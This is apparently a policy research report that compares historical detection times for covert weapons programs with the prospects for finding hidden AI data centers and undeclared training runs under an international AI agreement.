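Meanwhile, the Americans became less sure about the enrichment program. In 2007 a senior intelligence official told the Senate that the United States had only medium confidence that it still existed. On November 12, 2010, North Korea showed a new enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues who were touring Yongbyon with him. Hecker described the plant as modern and small but industrial in scale (Hecker 2010, *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*).

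From a control room above the hall, the visitors saw about 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker (2010) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he was stunned by the plant's size and sophistication, though not surprised that North Korea had finally admitted to enriching uranium. His hosts told him that the plant was making low enriched uranium for a new power reactor, according to WBUR's *Scientist* (2010). They gave its capacity as 8,000 SWU a year, nearly the same as Iran's IR-6 cascades at Fordow in early 2025. With its cascades rearranged, the plant would therefore also have needed about seven months to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb.

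The engineers said they had begun work on the plant in April 2009, the month North Korea again expelled inspectors from Yongbyon. Nineteen months is very fast for a country's first enrichment plant. Centrifuges take years to develop, manufacture and test, so North Korea had most likely built and run them at an earlier site. Outsiders had known of the program for eight years, but they had apparently missed both that site and the new plant, which stood in the country's most closely watched nuclear complex.

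No attack followed. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon in a deal that included American food aid, but the deal collapsed after North Korea launched a rocket that April. By 2013 the country had roughly doubled the size of the building, and by September 2017 it had carried out five more nuclear tests.

### Why Israel attacked and nobody attacked North Korea

Better evidence can't fully explain why Syria's reactor was destroyed and North Korea's enrichment plant was left running. The United States and Israel had the same photographs of Al Kibar and agreed on what they showed, but made opposite decisions about whether to attack. Doubts about the evidence on North Korea largely disappeared in November 2010, when a leading expert counted the centrifuges and published the plant's location, but no attack followed.

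The quality of the evidence did matter to the United States in 2007. Bush later wrote that he had told Olmert he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said the reactor was part of a weapons program. In 2003 he had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that the intelligence failure over Iraq left the agencies unwilling to support another major military operation based mainly on their own information.

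It is less clear that stronger evidence would have changed Bush's mind. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Lewis quotes, Hayden stressed the low confidence level to discourage an attack. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), who all took part in the deliberations, call Woodward's version misleading in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*. But Makovsky also describes officials who had reasons to avoid a strike whatever the evidence. The United States was already fighting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a third, with Syria and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. Once that war had been avoided, the administration spoke more firmly. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), the White House said it had "good reason to believe" that the reactor wasn't for peaceful purposes, though officials told reporters the same day that their confidence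 was still low.

The type of target explains more of the difference. Al Kibar was a single building that Syria couldn't move and would have needed years to replace. North Korea's centrifuges could fit into almost any large hall, and nobody could have bombed them in 2002 without knowing where they were. But North Korea also had a vulnerable target at a known location, the Yongbyon reactor that Al Kibar resembled, which stood idle until early 2003. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but decided against it, and the Bush administration didn't attack as North Korea prepared to restart the reactor.

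The biggest difference between the two cases was how each country could retaliate. Seoul, a city of millions, is within range of North Korean artillery, and American troops are stationed in South Korea. By 2002 the CIA thought North Korea might already have one or two nuclear weapons, and its 2006 nuclear test made the danger plain. South Korea would have suffered most from a war, so it had good reason to oppose one. Israel was the country most exposed to Syrian retaliation, but it also felt most threatened by the reactor and chose to take the risk.

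Ynet reports that Syria had missiles with chemical warheads that could reach all of Israel. The CIA's analysts expected Assad to go to war over an air strike, because he had been humiliated in 2005, when international pressure drove his troops out of Lebanon. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, thought he wouldn't, because fighting back would force him to explain what Israel had bombed and admit to breaking his obligations to the IAEA.

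Israel planned the attack around that judgment. It used a small force and claimed no credit, so Assad could pretend nothing important had happened. Syria announced that Israeli planes had dropped munitions on deserted areas and didn't retaliate. Hayden later said Dagan had been right and his own analysts wrong. The United States kept its evidence from the public for more than seven months because officials feared that releasing it would push Syria to respond. Israel didn't acknowledge the attack until March 2018, according to WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018).

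Fear of retaliation is the explanation that best fits the record, but two countries are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences between them. North Korea borders China, its ally, and by 2010 destroying one plant wouldn't have taken away its bombs. The Syrian case also shows that governments can misjudge the risk of retaliation, and that an attacker can reduce it by making it possible for the other side to stay silent about the attack.

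### What determines response time

| | Al Kibar | North Korean enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work begins | 2001 | Between 1993 (cooperation with Khan) and about 2000 (CIA estimate for the centrifuge program) |
| Good evidence | March 2007 | 2002 for the program, November 2010 for the Yongbyon plant |
| Detection time | About 6 years | 2 to 9 years for the program, 19 months for the plant |
| Main response | Air strike | Negotiations and sanctions |
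| Response time | 6 months | No response has stopped it |

Israel took six months to respond, which is short by the standards of these cases but still about five weeks longer than a training run the size of Grok 4's would take on 100,000 H100s. Israel also had unusually clear photographs, an immobile target, an enemy that preferred to keep quiet, and a deadline that everyone involved could see approaching.

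Agreeing in advance on what counts as proof might have shortened the 60 days of checking and the 26 days of debate in Washington. Governments could make such an agreement for covert AI training, but they would still face a version of Hayden's problem, because they would have to establish what the chips in a building were being used for.

Preparation does much less to reduce the fear of retaliation. The countries with the most AI chips, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so attacking a data center in either would be more like bombing North Korea than bombing Syria. A rival might have strong evidence and know the data center's exact location, yet still spend the whole training run looking for a response that didn't carry too great a risk of retaliation.

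## How quickly intelligence services found other weapons programs

The secret programs in Iran, Syria and North Korea ran for between about six months and nine years before outsiders had good evidence of them. Detection times for other weapons programs show a similar spread. If discovery takes four years on average, a secret effort that lasts only six months will usually finish unnoticed. This conclusion rests on few dated cases, because most research has measured how accurate intelligence estimates were rather than how soon the first one came.

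### How often estimates were right

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass used government archives to compare what American, British, West German and East German intelligence services wrote about other countries' nuclear programs during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European services got half of theirs wrong. He also reported that since the 1960s, underestimates of a program had been ten times as common as overestimates, such as the American claims about Iraq in 2003.

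An estimate counts as right if it agrees with what historians now believe. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* applies this method to Israel, using today's consensus about the program as the standard. That consensus is only an outline, because Israel still doesn't admit to having nuclear weapons. A service can also get a high score from easy questions, for example by reporting every year that Denmark isn't building a bomb.

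Nicholas Miller (2022), in the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, applied a stricter rule to American estimates from 1957 to 1966 of other countries' nuclear intentions. A forecast counted as right if it gave an event a more than 50 percent chance and the event happened in the stated period, or if it gave a lower chance and the event didn't happen. Miller set aside 54 of the 253 assessments because words like "could" or "might" made them untestable. Close to 80 percent of the rest were right.

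The score rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960, and a similar estimate from 1974 scored 89 percent. Easy questions don't explain the rise, because judgments that a country was heading for nuclear weapons also improved, from 44 percent correct in 1957 and 1958 to 84 percent from 1960 to 1966.

Satellites don't seem to explain why the estimates improved either, although the first American spy satellites, called Corona, arrived in mid-1959. The United States pointed them at countries such as China, India and Israel, but the estimates improved most clearly for allies such as West Germany and Japan. Miller concludes that analysts learned from their early mistakes.

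In Miller's study, analysts' errors in the 1950s were mostly predictions that countries would build bombs when those countries never tried. Bollfrass found that later analysts underestimated how far existing programs had come. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict nuclear programs, also describes errors in both directions. Underestimates help a covert project more, because they lead other governments to think they have more time than they do.

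These percentages don't measure how quickly a service detected a program. A service that missed a program for its first five years and described it correctly for the next twenty would score 80 percent.

### What made programs easier or harder to judge

Intelligence tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, according to Bollfrass. He thinks inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they only check the accounts of declared plants. Part of the correlation may instead arise because governments with nothing to hide have less reason to refuse inspections. Analysts also learned from treaty negotiations, where a government's refusal to accept a particular restriction hinted at which options it wanted to keep open.

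Intelligence services judged import-heavy programs less accurately than others, even though foreign purchases leave a trail. American and British intelligence were watching A. Q. Khan while he was still buying parts for Pakistan, but they underestimated Pakistan's progress. An analyst who sees some of the purchases can't tell from them how many others there were or whether the parts work.

The evidence is mixed on whether a nuclear program's size makes it easier to detect and assess. Bollfrass found that intelligence services judged large and complex programs less accurately, especially in countries that produced nuclear energy. Miller argues that a civilian nuclear energy program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected. Both can be right, since a large program gives outsiders more to notice and more to interpret. But Miller's view conflicts with the National Academies'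 *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), which considers weapons work harder to find inside a large civil program.

A centrifuge plant is much harder to detect than a reactor. By the National Academies' figures, a reactor that makes ten significant quantities of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. A centrifuge plant that makes ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year needs about 10,000 square meters of floor and only 300 kilowatts of power, much like an ordinary large commercial building. Air sampling doesn't help much, because such a plant might release less than a gram of enriched uranium a year.

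Syria had been building its reactor for four years, and nobody had identified it, when the National Academies wrote in 2005 that plutonium production was practically impossible to hide. Heat would have revealed the reactor only after it started running, and Israel thought it would be too late to bomb it by then.

### Early warning, but early compared with the first bomb

The National Academies also reviewed the American record country by country and concluded that "in every known case" the United States had noticed a nuclear weapons effort relatively early and well before the country pursuing it had a bomb. That conclusion can't account for programs that remain undiscovered. Nuclear programs also usually took many years, so detection could take several years and still count as early.

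Early notice often wasn't enough to stop a program. The Americans knew of Pakistan's effort by the mid-1970s and cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979, but Pakistan still built a bomb. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington, but South Africa built six bombs in the following decade. American analysts found China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou but wrote in 1962 that it probably couldn't make weapons-grade uranium before 1965. China tested a bomb containing uranium from Lanzhou in October 1964.

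India's nuclear tests are a closer parallel to a short training run, because the preparations were brief and took place within a program that outsiders already knew about. Hansen describes four attempts:

| Year | Did US intelligence notice the preparations? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | No, analysts thought the drilling was for water or oil | India tested |
| 1982 | Yes | India canceled after learning that the Americans knew |
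| 1995 | Yes | India didn't test after a warning about sanctions and a call from President Clinton |
| 1998 | No | India tested |

Years of watching India did not ensure that intelligence services would notice the few weeks in which it prepared its 1998 nuclear tests. Indian crews worked at night or when no satellite was overhead, buried their cables and returned each vehicle to the same parking place before morning. Indian officials had also assured American diplomats that they had no plans to test. A satellite reportedly photographed unusual activity in early May, but analysts were slow to study the images.

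### The Nuclear Latency dataset

A list of every secret plant, with the dates when construction began and when outsiders found it, would show how long detection took. The Nuclear Latency dataset is the closest thing to such a list. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced the dataset, which then covered 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent fuel. Of the 31 countries that built either kind of plant, 21 built at least one in secret. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016) describes a later version with 253 plants.

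The dataset doesn't include discovery dates. According to the column list in *nl_1.2_df*, a documentation page, it records the years of construction and operation and whether a plant was covert. For example, Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu is marked as covert, with construction from 1979 to 1987, but the dataset doesn't record that Argentina announced the plant in 1983. Looking up such dates for every covert plant would provide a much better basis for estimating detection times than a handful of famous cases.

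Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of plants would still be incomplete. They required at least two independent sources for each plant, so the list can't include plants that nobody has found. It also excludes reactors, such as Al Kibar.

### The Soviet bomb: known, but expected four years later

The United States learned of the Soviet atomic program soon after the Second World War. Its mistake was about completion time. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts:

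| Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
| --- | --- |
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Other guesses were further off. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted it would take the Soviets 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought they would never build one.

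The analysts' main error was assuming that a uranium shortage would hold back the Soviet program. Prewar geological surveys had suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. But from December 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Each month's shipments were enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal.

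The analysts saw these figures and relied on the geological evidence. In June 1947 they called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb, but the Soviets had one four months before that. They were also looking for the wrong kind of reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA tracked Soviet heavy water production without knowing that the Soviets had chosen to make their plutonium in a graphite reactor.

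Historians disagree about why this happened. Reviewers in *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* blame the exclusion of outside scientists from intelligence work after the war. Steury points out that the analysts were themselves nuclear physicists and engineers, and suggests they may have been too used to hard data to trust a spy's report.

The Americans detected the first Soviet nuclear test within weeks, using a surveillance system that the Soviets didn't know about, as Burr describes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. An AI training run produces no equivalent of the radioactive debris that revealed the test.

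### Dimona: found two to five years after the start

Israeli Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion began planning a nuclear program in 1955. Israel made a secret agreement with France in 1957 and was digging at Dimona, in the Negev desert, by 1958. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) found that American diplomats probably first heard of the reactor in late July 1960, from an American businessman who had heard about it from an Israeli oil executive. When the ambassador's party flew near the site that September and asked about it, an Israeli official said it was a textile plant.

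American aircraft photographed the construction of an Israeli reactor complex in the late 1950s, according to the National Academies, but as with Al Kibar, this was well before anyone knew what the pictures showed. The first formal estimate, in December 1960, concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose.

Cohen and Burr argue that an earlier discovery might have ended the project, because in 1958 or 1959 it still depended on France and Norway, and the United States could have put pressure on both. The argument is plausible but can't be tested, and it is less convincing because the Americans still had years after 1960 before Israel built a weapon and didn't stop it. The question of weapons remained unresolved in American reports until the late 1960s, according to Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal when US learned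 Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*. Israel assembled its first devices on the eve of the June 1967 war, as Bunk recounts.

Other services did worse. According to the Wilson Center, West German intelligence told a minister in 1985 that it had still found no proof of Israeli nuclear weapons.

### Iraq's enrichment effort and the Soviet biological program

Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor set the Iraqi program back a few years but led Iraq to continue it in secret. Hansen writes that by 1990 the program was more advanced than most outsiders knew. From about 1982, Iraqi scientists worked on electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium through a magnetic field so that the lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States had used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

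This work went undetected for about nine years, although IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s. They learned of it only after the 1991 Gulf War, with help from a defector, and in June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. The National Academies later wrote that this method is so much easier to detect than centrifuges that a state trying to hide its enrichment would be very unlikely to choose it if it could get centrifuges.

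The National Academies count Iraq among the programs noticed early, because there was plenty of evidence of a nuclear buildup in the 1980s and Iraq never finished a bomb. That classification is fair for the program as a whole. But a government that knows a program exists will still badly misjudge how much time is left if it has missed the program's main route to bomb material.

The Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden for longer. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that made vaccines and medicines but also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

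Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Good evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in the Biopreparat network, defected to Britain and described the network. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, gave the Americans a fuller account after he emigrated in 1992. Satellites could photograph the buildings throughout, but a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from above.

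### A simple model of discovery

Suppose that outsiders have the same chance of discovering a secret effort in every year it continues, and that discovery takes four years on average. The probability that the effort is still hidden after t years is then

e^(−t/4)

An average of four years before discovery corresponds to a 22 percent chance of discovery each year. At that rate, 88 percent of efforts are still secret after six months, 37 percent after four years (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.37), and 8 percent after ten years. Half are discovered within 2.8 years, but a few stay secret long enough to raise the average to four.

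If outsiders need six months to respond, as Israel did in Syria, they have to discover a four-year effort within its first three and a half years, and the chance of that is 58 percent. They can't stop a six-month effort unless they find it before it starts.

The four-year average is an assumption, which the dated cases can check roughly:

| Program | Start | Good evidence | Detection time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
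| Soviet bomb | 1945, when Stalin made it a priority | 1946 | About 1 year |
| Dimona | 1955 (decision) to 1958 (digging) | 1960 | 2 to 5 years |
| Iraqi enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | About 9 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 or 1974 | 1989 | 15 to 16 years |

The average for these four is a little over seven years, using the midpoint of each range. Adding Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and North Korea's enrichment program brings the average down to 5.7 years, or 4.3 without the biological program. With a four-year average, the model predicts that about three of the eight would stay hidden for more than four years and probably none or one for more than ten. In fact, four stayed hidden for more than four years, and one of those for more than ten.

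Four years is a reasonable guess for nuclear programs, but eight cases can't establish it. Even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with any average from about 3 to 13 years. They aren't random, because the list favors programs famous for escaping notice. Including programs that the Americans spotted early, such as Pakistan's and Taiwan's, would shorten the average. Programs nobody has found would lengthen it, but they can't be counted, since a state that gave up a secret effort after two years and destroyed the records may have left nothing to find.

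### When the chance of discovery changes

The chance of discovery probably rises as a program grows. South Africa's bomb program employed about 1,000 people over its life but never more than 300 at once, according to the National Academies. If a program could be discovered only through leaks, and each person had about a 1 in 1,200 chance of exposing it in a given year, a program of 300 people would stay secret for an average of four years. With 1,000 people working at the same time, the average would fall to 1.2 years.

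Each figure below is the probability that an effort is still hidden, assuming a constant chance of detection in every column except the last. In the last column, the chance starts at zero and rises steadily, while the average time to detection stays at four years.

| Time since start | Average of 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years, rising chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 145 days | 82% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
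| 6 months | 78% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| 2 years | 37% | 61% | 78% | 82% |
| 4 years | 14% | 37% | 61% | 46% |
| 10 years | Under 1% | 8% | 29% | Under 1% |

The six-month result changes little across the columns, while the four-year result ranges from 14 to 61 percent. The model is therefore much more useful for a short training run than for a whole project that includes building a data center.

If the chance of detection rises over time, a project is less likely to be found in its first months, but a training run comes near the end, when the site is complete and the staff is largest. For a project that has stayed secret for four years, the last column implies an 81 percent chance of staying secret for six more months, compared with 88 percent if the chance of detection is constant.

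Detection has also improved since most of these cases, because governments have better satellites and far more data to search, and private companies sell detailed images to anyone. But North Korea built its 2010 enrichment plant unnoticed in a complex that the United States watched closely, and India's crews in 1998 knew how to hide their work from satellites. Eight cases are too few to show a trend. To have an even chance of discovering a six-month effort before it ended, outsiders would have to cut the average detection time from four years to less than nine months.

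## How a hidden AI data center could be found, and how soon

A large AI data center is much easier to spot than an enrichment plant. The centrifuge plant in the National Academies' example uses about 300 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses about 100 megawatts, more than 300 times as much, and has to release nearly all of it as heat. Outsiders have a good chance of noticing a site that large, most likely before it starts running. But a state could do an undeclared training run in a known data center, and outsiders would see almost nothing new.

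### Signs of a secret site and of a secret run

| Sign | Secret facility | Undeclared run in a known facility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | Visible from land clearing onward, often more than a year before the chips run | None, unless the owner expands the site |
| Chip deliveries | Roughly three months before the chips start work | None if the chips are already in place |
| Power supply | Substation and lines during construction, then a large steady load | The load may hardly change |
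| Cooling equipment | Visible late in construction, with moving fans or vapor once the site runs | No change |
| Insiders | Planners, builders, suppliers and staff, from the beginning | A smaller group, from the planning of the run |

Satellites can record each stage of a data center's construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages in order as cleared land, foundations, a steel frame, a roof, outer walls, and electrical and cooling equipment. Until that equipment appears, the building could be mistaken for a warehouse. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together identify an AI data center.

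Epoch AI's analysts also count a site's cooling fans and measure their size to estimate how much heat the site can remove. From that they estimate its power and roughly how many chips it holds. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is far more accurate than the early estimate of Natanz's capacity, which was off by a factor of six, but the method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. An early calculation for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin gave an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another.

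Electricity use is harder to interpret. Scher and colleagues compare the demand of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, and note that public satellite images show the transmission lines to factories with similar needs. Utility records could reveal a load that barely changes between day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would have to rule out such sites one by one, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter.

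Infrared satellites can look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. This sign appears only after the chips start running, which may be too late.

Large sites also involve many people. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If each of them had the 1 in 1,200 yearly chance of exposing a secret that was assumed earlier for South Africa's bomb program, the average time to a leak would be under five months. A leak would actually take longer, because most builders would have no reason to think they were working on anything but an ordinary data center. Far fewer people would know what the chips are for.

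In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes paying whistleblowers to come forward. The proposal is modeled on an American program for reporting financial crime, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for the whistleblower's family might help too. But Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

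### The 10-megawatt threshold

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites can find most data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to detect.

Larger sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive equipment outside.

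The main empirical evidence is a test by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. In the test, the program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four small sites are too few to show the size at which detection starts to fail. The test included no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might have recognized one of 5 megawatts. The test also doesn't rule out a moderate success rate on small sites, because a program that found half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴).

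The share of data centers that the program recognized also leaves out false alarms. If analysts ran such a program on 100,000 industrial buildings and it wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, they would have to check 1,000 ordinary buildings in search of perhaps one secret site.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of public data. They think the analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

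The figure isn't a guarantee above 10 megawatts either. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Thirty thousand Trainium2 chips would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents, twice the threshold. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state deliberately hides it. They consider hiding 100,000 difficult but not impossible, and say the effect of deliberate hiding is very uncertain. Nobody has tested Clymer's program or any other public method against a site whose owner was trying to deceive observers.

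In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge the seabed an unlikely place for a secret training run, mainly because large clusters need constant hands-on repairs. An underwater site would be hard to detect once running, but building and maintaining it would depend on a small number of shipyards and specialized ships that outsiders can watch.

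Inspectors would also have more places to check if they had to include smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which they think is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. As a rough illustration, 20 inspection teams that each checked one site a week could visit 1,325 sites in about 15 months and 30,000 sites in about 29 years.

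### What public researchers have located

Epoch AI's public map began with 13 of the largest AI data centers in the United States, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In November 2025 the sites on the map held an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis uses this figure, which is now out of date. By September 2026 the share had risen to 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

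The map's coverage doesn't measure what share of data centers Epoch AI could detect, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the remaining computing power may be in data centers it hasn't studied. The rise in coverage from 15 to 46 percent in 13 months shows how much more a small private group can locate with more work. Still, Epoch AI expects to miss obscure sites and says many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

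Companies also helped Epoch AI find their sites. Its researchers usually begin with an announcement, a news story, a database or a social media post, then turn to satellite images and building permits. They found Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, after The New York Times reported that the company had some in the area. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. A secret state project would make no announcements and might publish no permits.

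The Federation of American Scientists thinks visible-light satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers and work better for tracking the construction of known ones. This need not contradict Koopmanschap and Barten, since recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than deciding which pictures to examine. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, a single set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that but would still need a way to sort through the images.

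Chip sales offer another way to search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

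The limit isn't very reassuring, since a million chips is about ten times the number needed to finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in five months. It also covers only the chips that were counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China, and it tracks who owns chips but not where they are or who uses them. Chips that a cloud company rents to an AI developer still count as the cloud company's.

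Sales figures are also slow. They come largely from companies' earnings reports, and Epoch AI assumes about three months between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data center. A large purchase by an unknown buyer might therefore show up in public figures only around the time the chips were first used. A government that required manufacturers to report each shipment would learn of the purchase much sooner.

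### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit agents, follow payments and point their own satellites at any site they choose. They could also use sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment or underground digging. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these sensors as tools for confirming a suspicion, since they have to be near the site.

Nobody outside the agencies knows how much this improves the odds. Scher thinks secret AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programs because only its data centers and chips have a notable physical footprint. Early research needs few chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. So an agency might have no physical sign of a project until the state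 begins to assemble a large cluster.

Inspectors could do more than intelligence agencies to shorten the time between suspicion and good evidence. Image analysts noticed the building at Al Kibar in 2004 or 2005, but it took until 2007 to establish that it was a reactor. Scher and colleagues point out that someone who walks into a data center can see at once what it is. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse, and an AI agreement could include the same provision. But no state has used it, according to Scher, and Iran's treatment of the Isfahan plant shows how long a government can keep inspectors waiting.

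Baker and colleagues add that suppliers could help reveal a hidden data center. Data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so the companies that make those parts may know about an unusual buyer before analysts can recognize the building in overhead images.

### How long a site takes to build, and when analysts notice

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stargate Abilene's builders planned on about two years. Some projects are much faster. Epoch AI projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years.

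Two sites show what outsiders could see at each stage. Khazna, an Emirati company, is building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is already running. The dates for Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Months since first visible work | What images or announcements showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ajman | 0 (May 2024) | Two fenced construction yards |
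| Ajman | 5 | Khazna announces the project |
| Ajman | 11 | Foundations still unfinished |
| Ajman | 18 | Roof well advanced |
| Ajman | 31 | Planned completion of the first phase |
| Horinger | 0 (October 2023) | Land clearing, after an official ceremony |
| Horinger | 16 | First building structurally complete |
| Horinger | 20 | First building running, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| Horinger | 34 | About 81,000 H100-equivalents running |

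Satellites recorded construction at Ajman five months before the announcement, but the analyst who noticed this was looking back at old images and already knew the location. The images from May 2024 showed only vehicles, building material and white storage units, which could have belonged to any construction project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month showed that it hadn't finished the foundations.

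A site can therefore be visible before anyone recognizes it as a data center. Epoch AI can get free, low-resolution images of most places about every three days, weather permitting, which are clear enough to show cleared land. The features that identify a data center appear much later. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

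A state might also begin with an ordinary data center. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio started as one in 2017, and Meta shifted it to advanced AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Its power was expected to grow from 319 to more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. Outsiders would have to notice such an expansion and ask what it was for.

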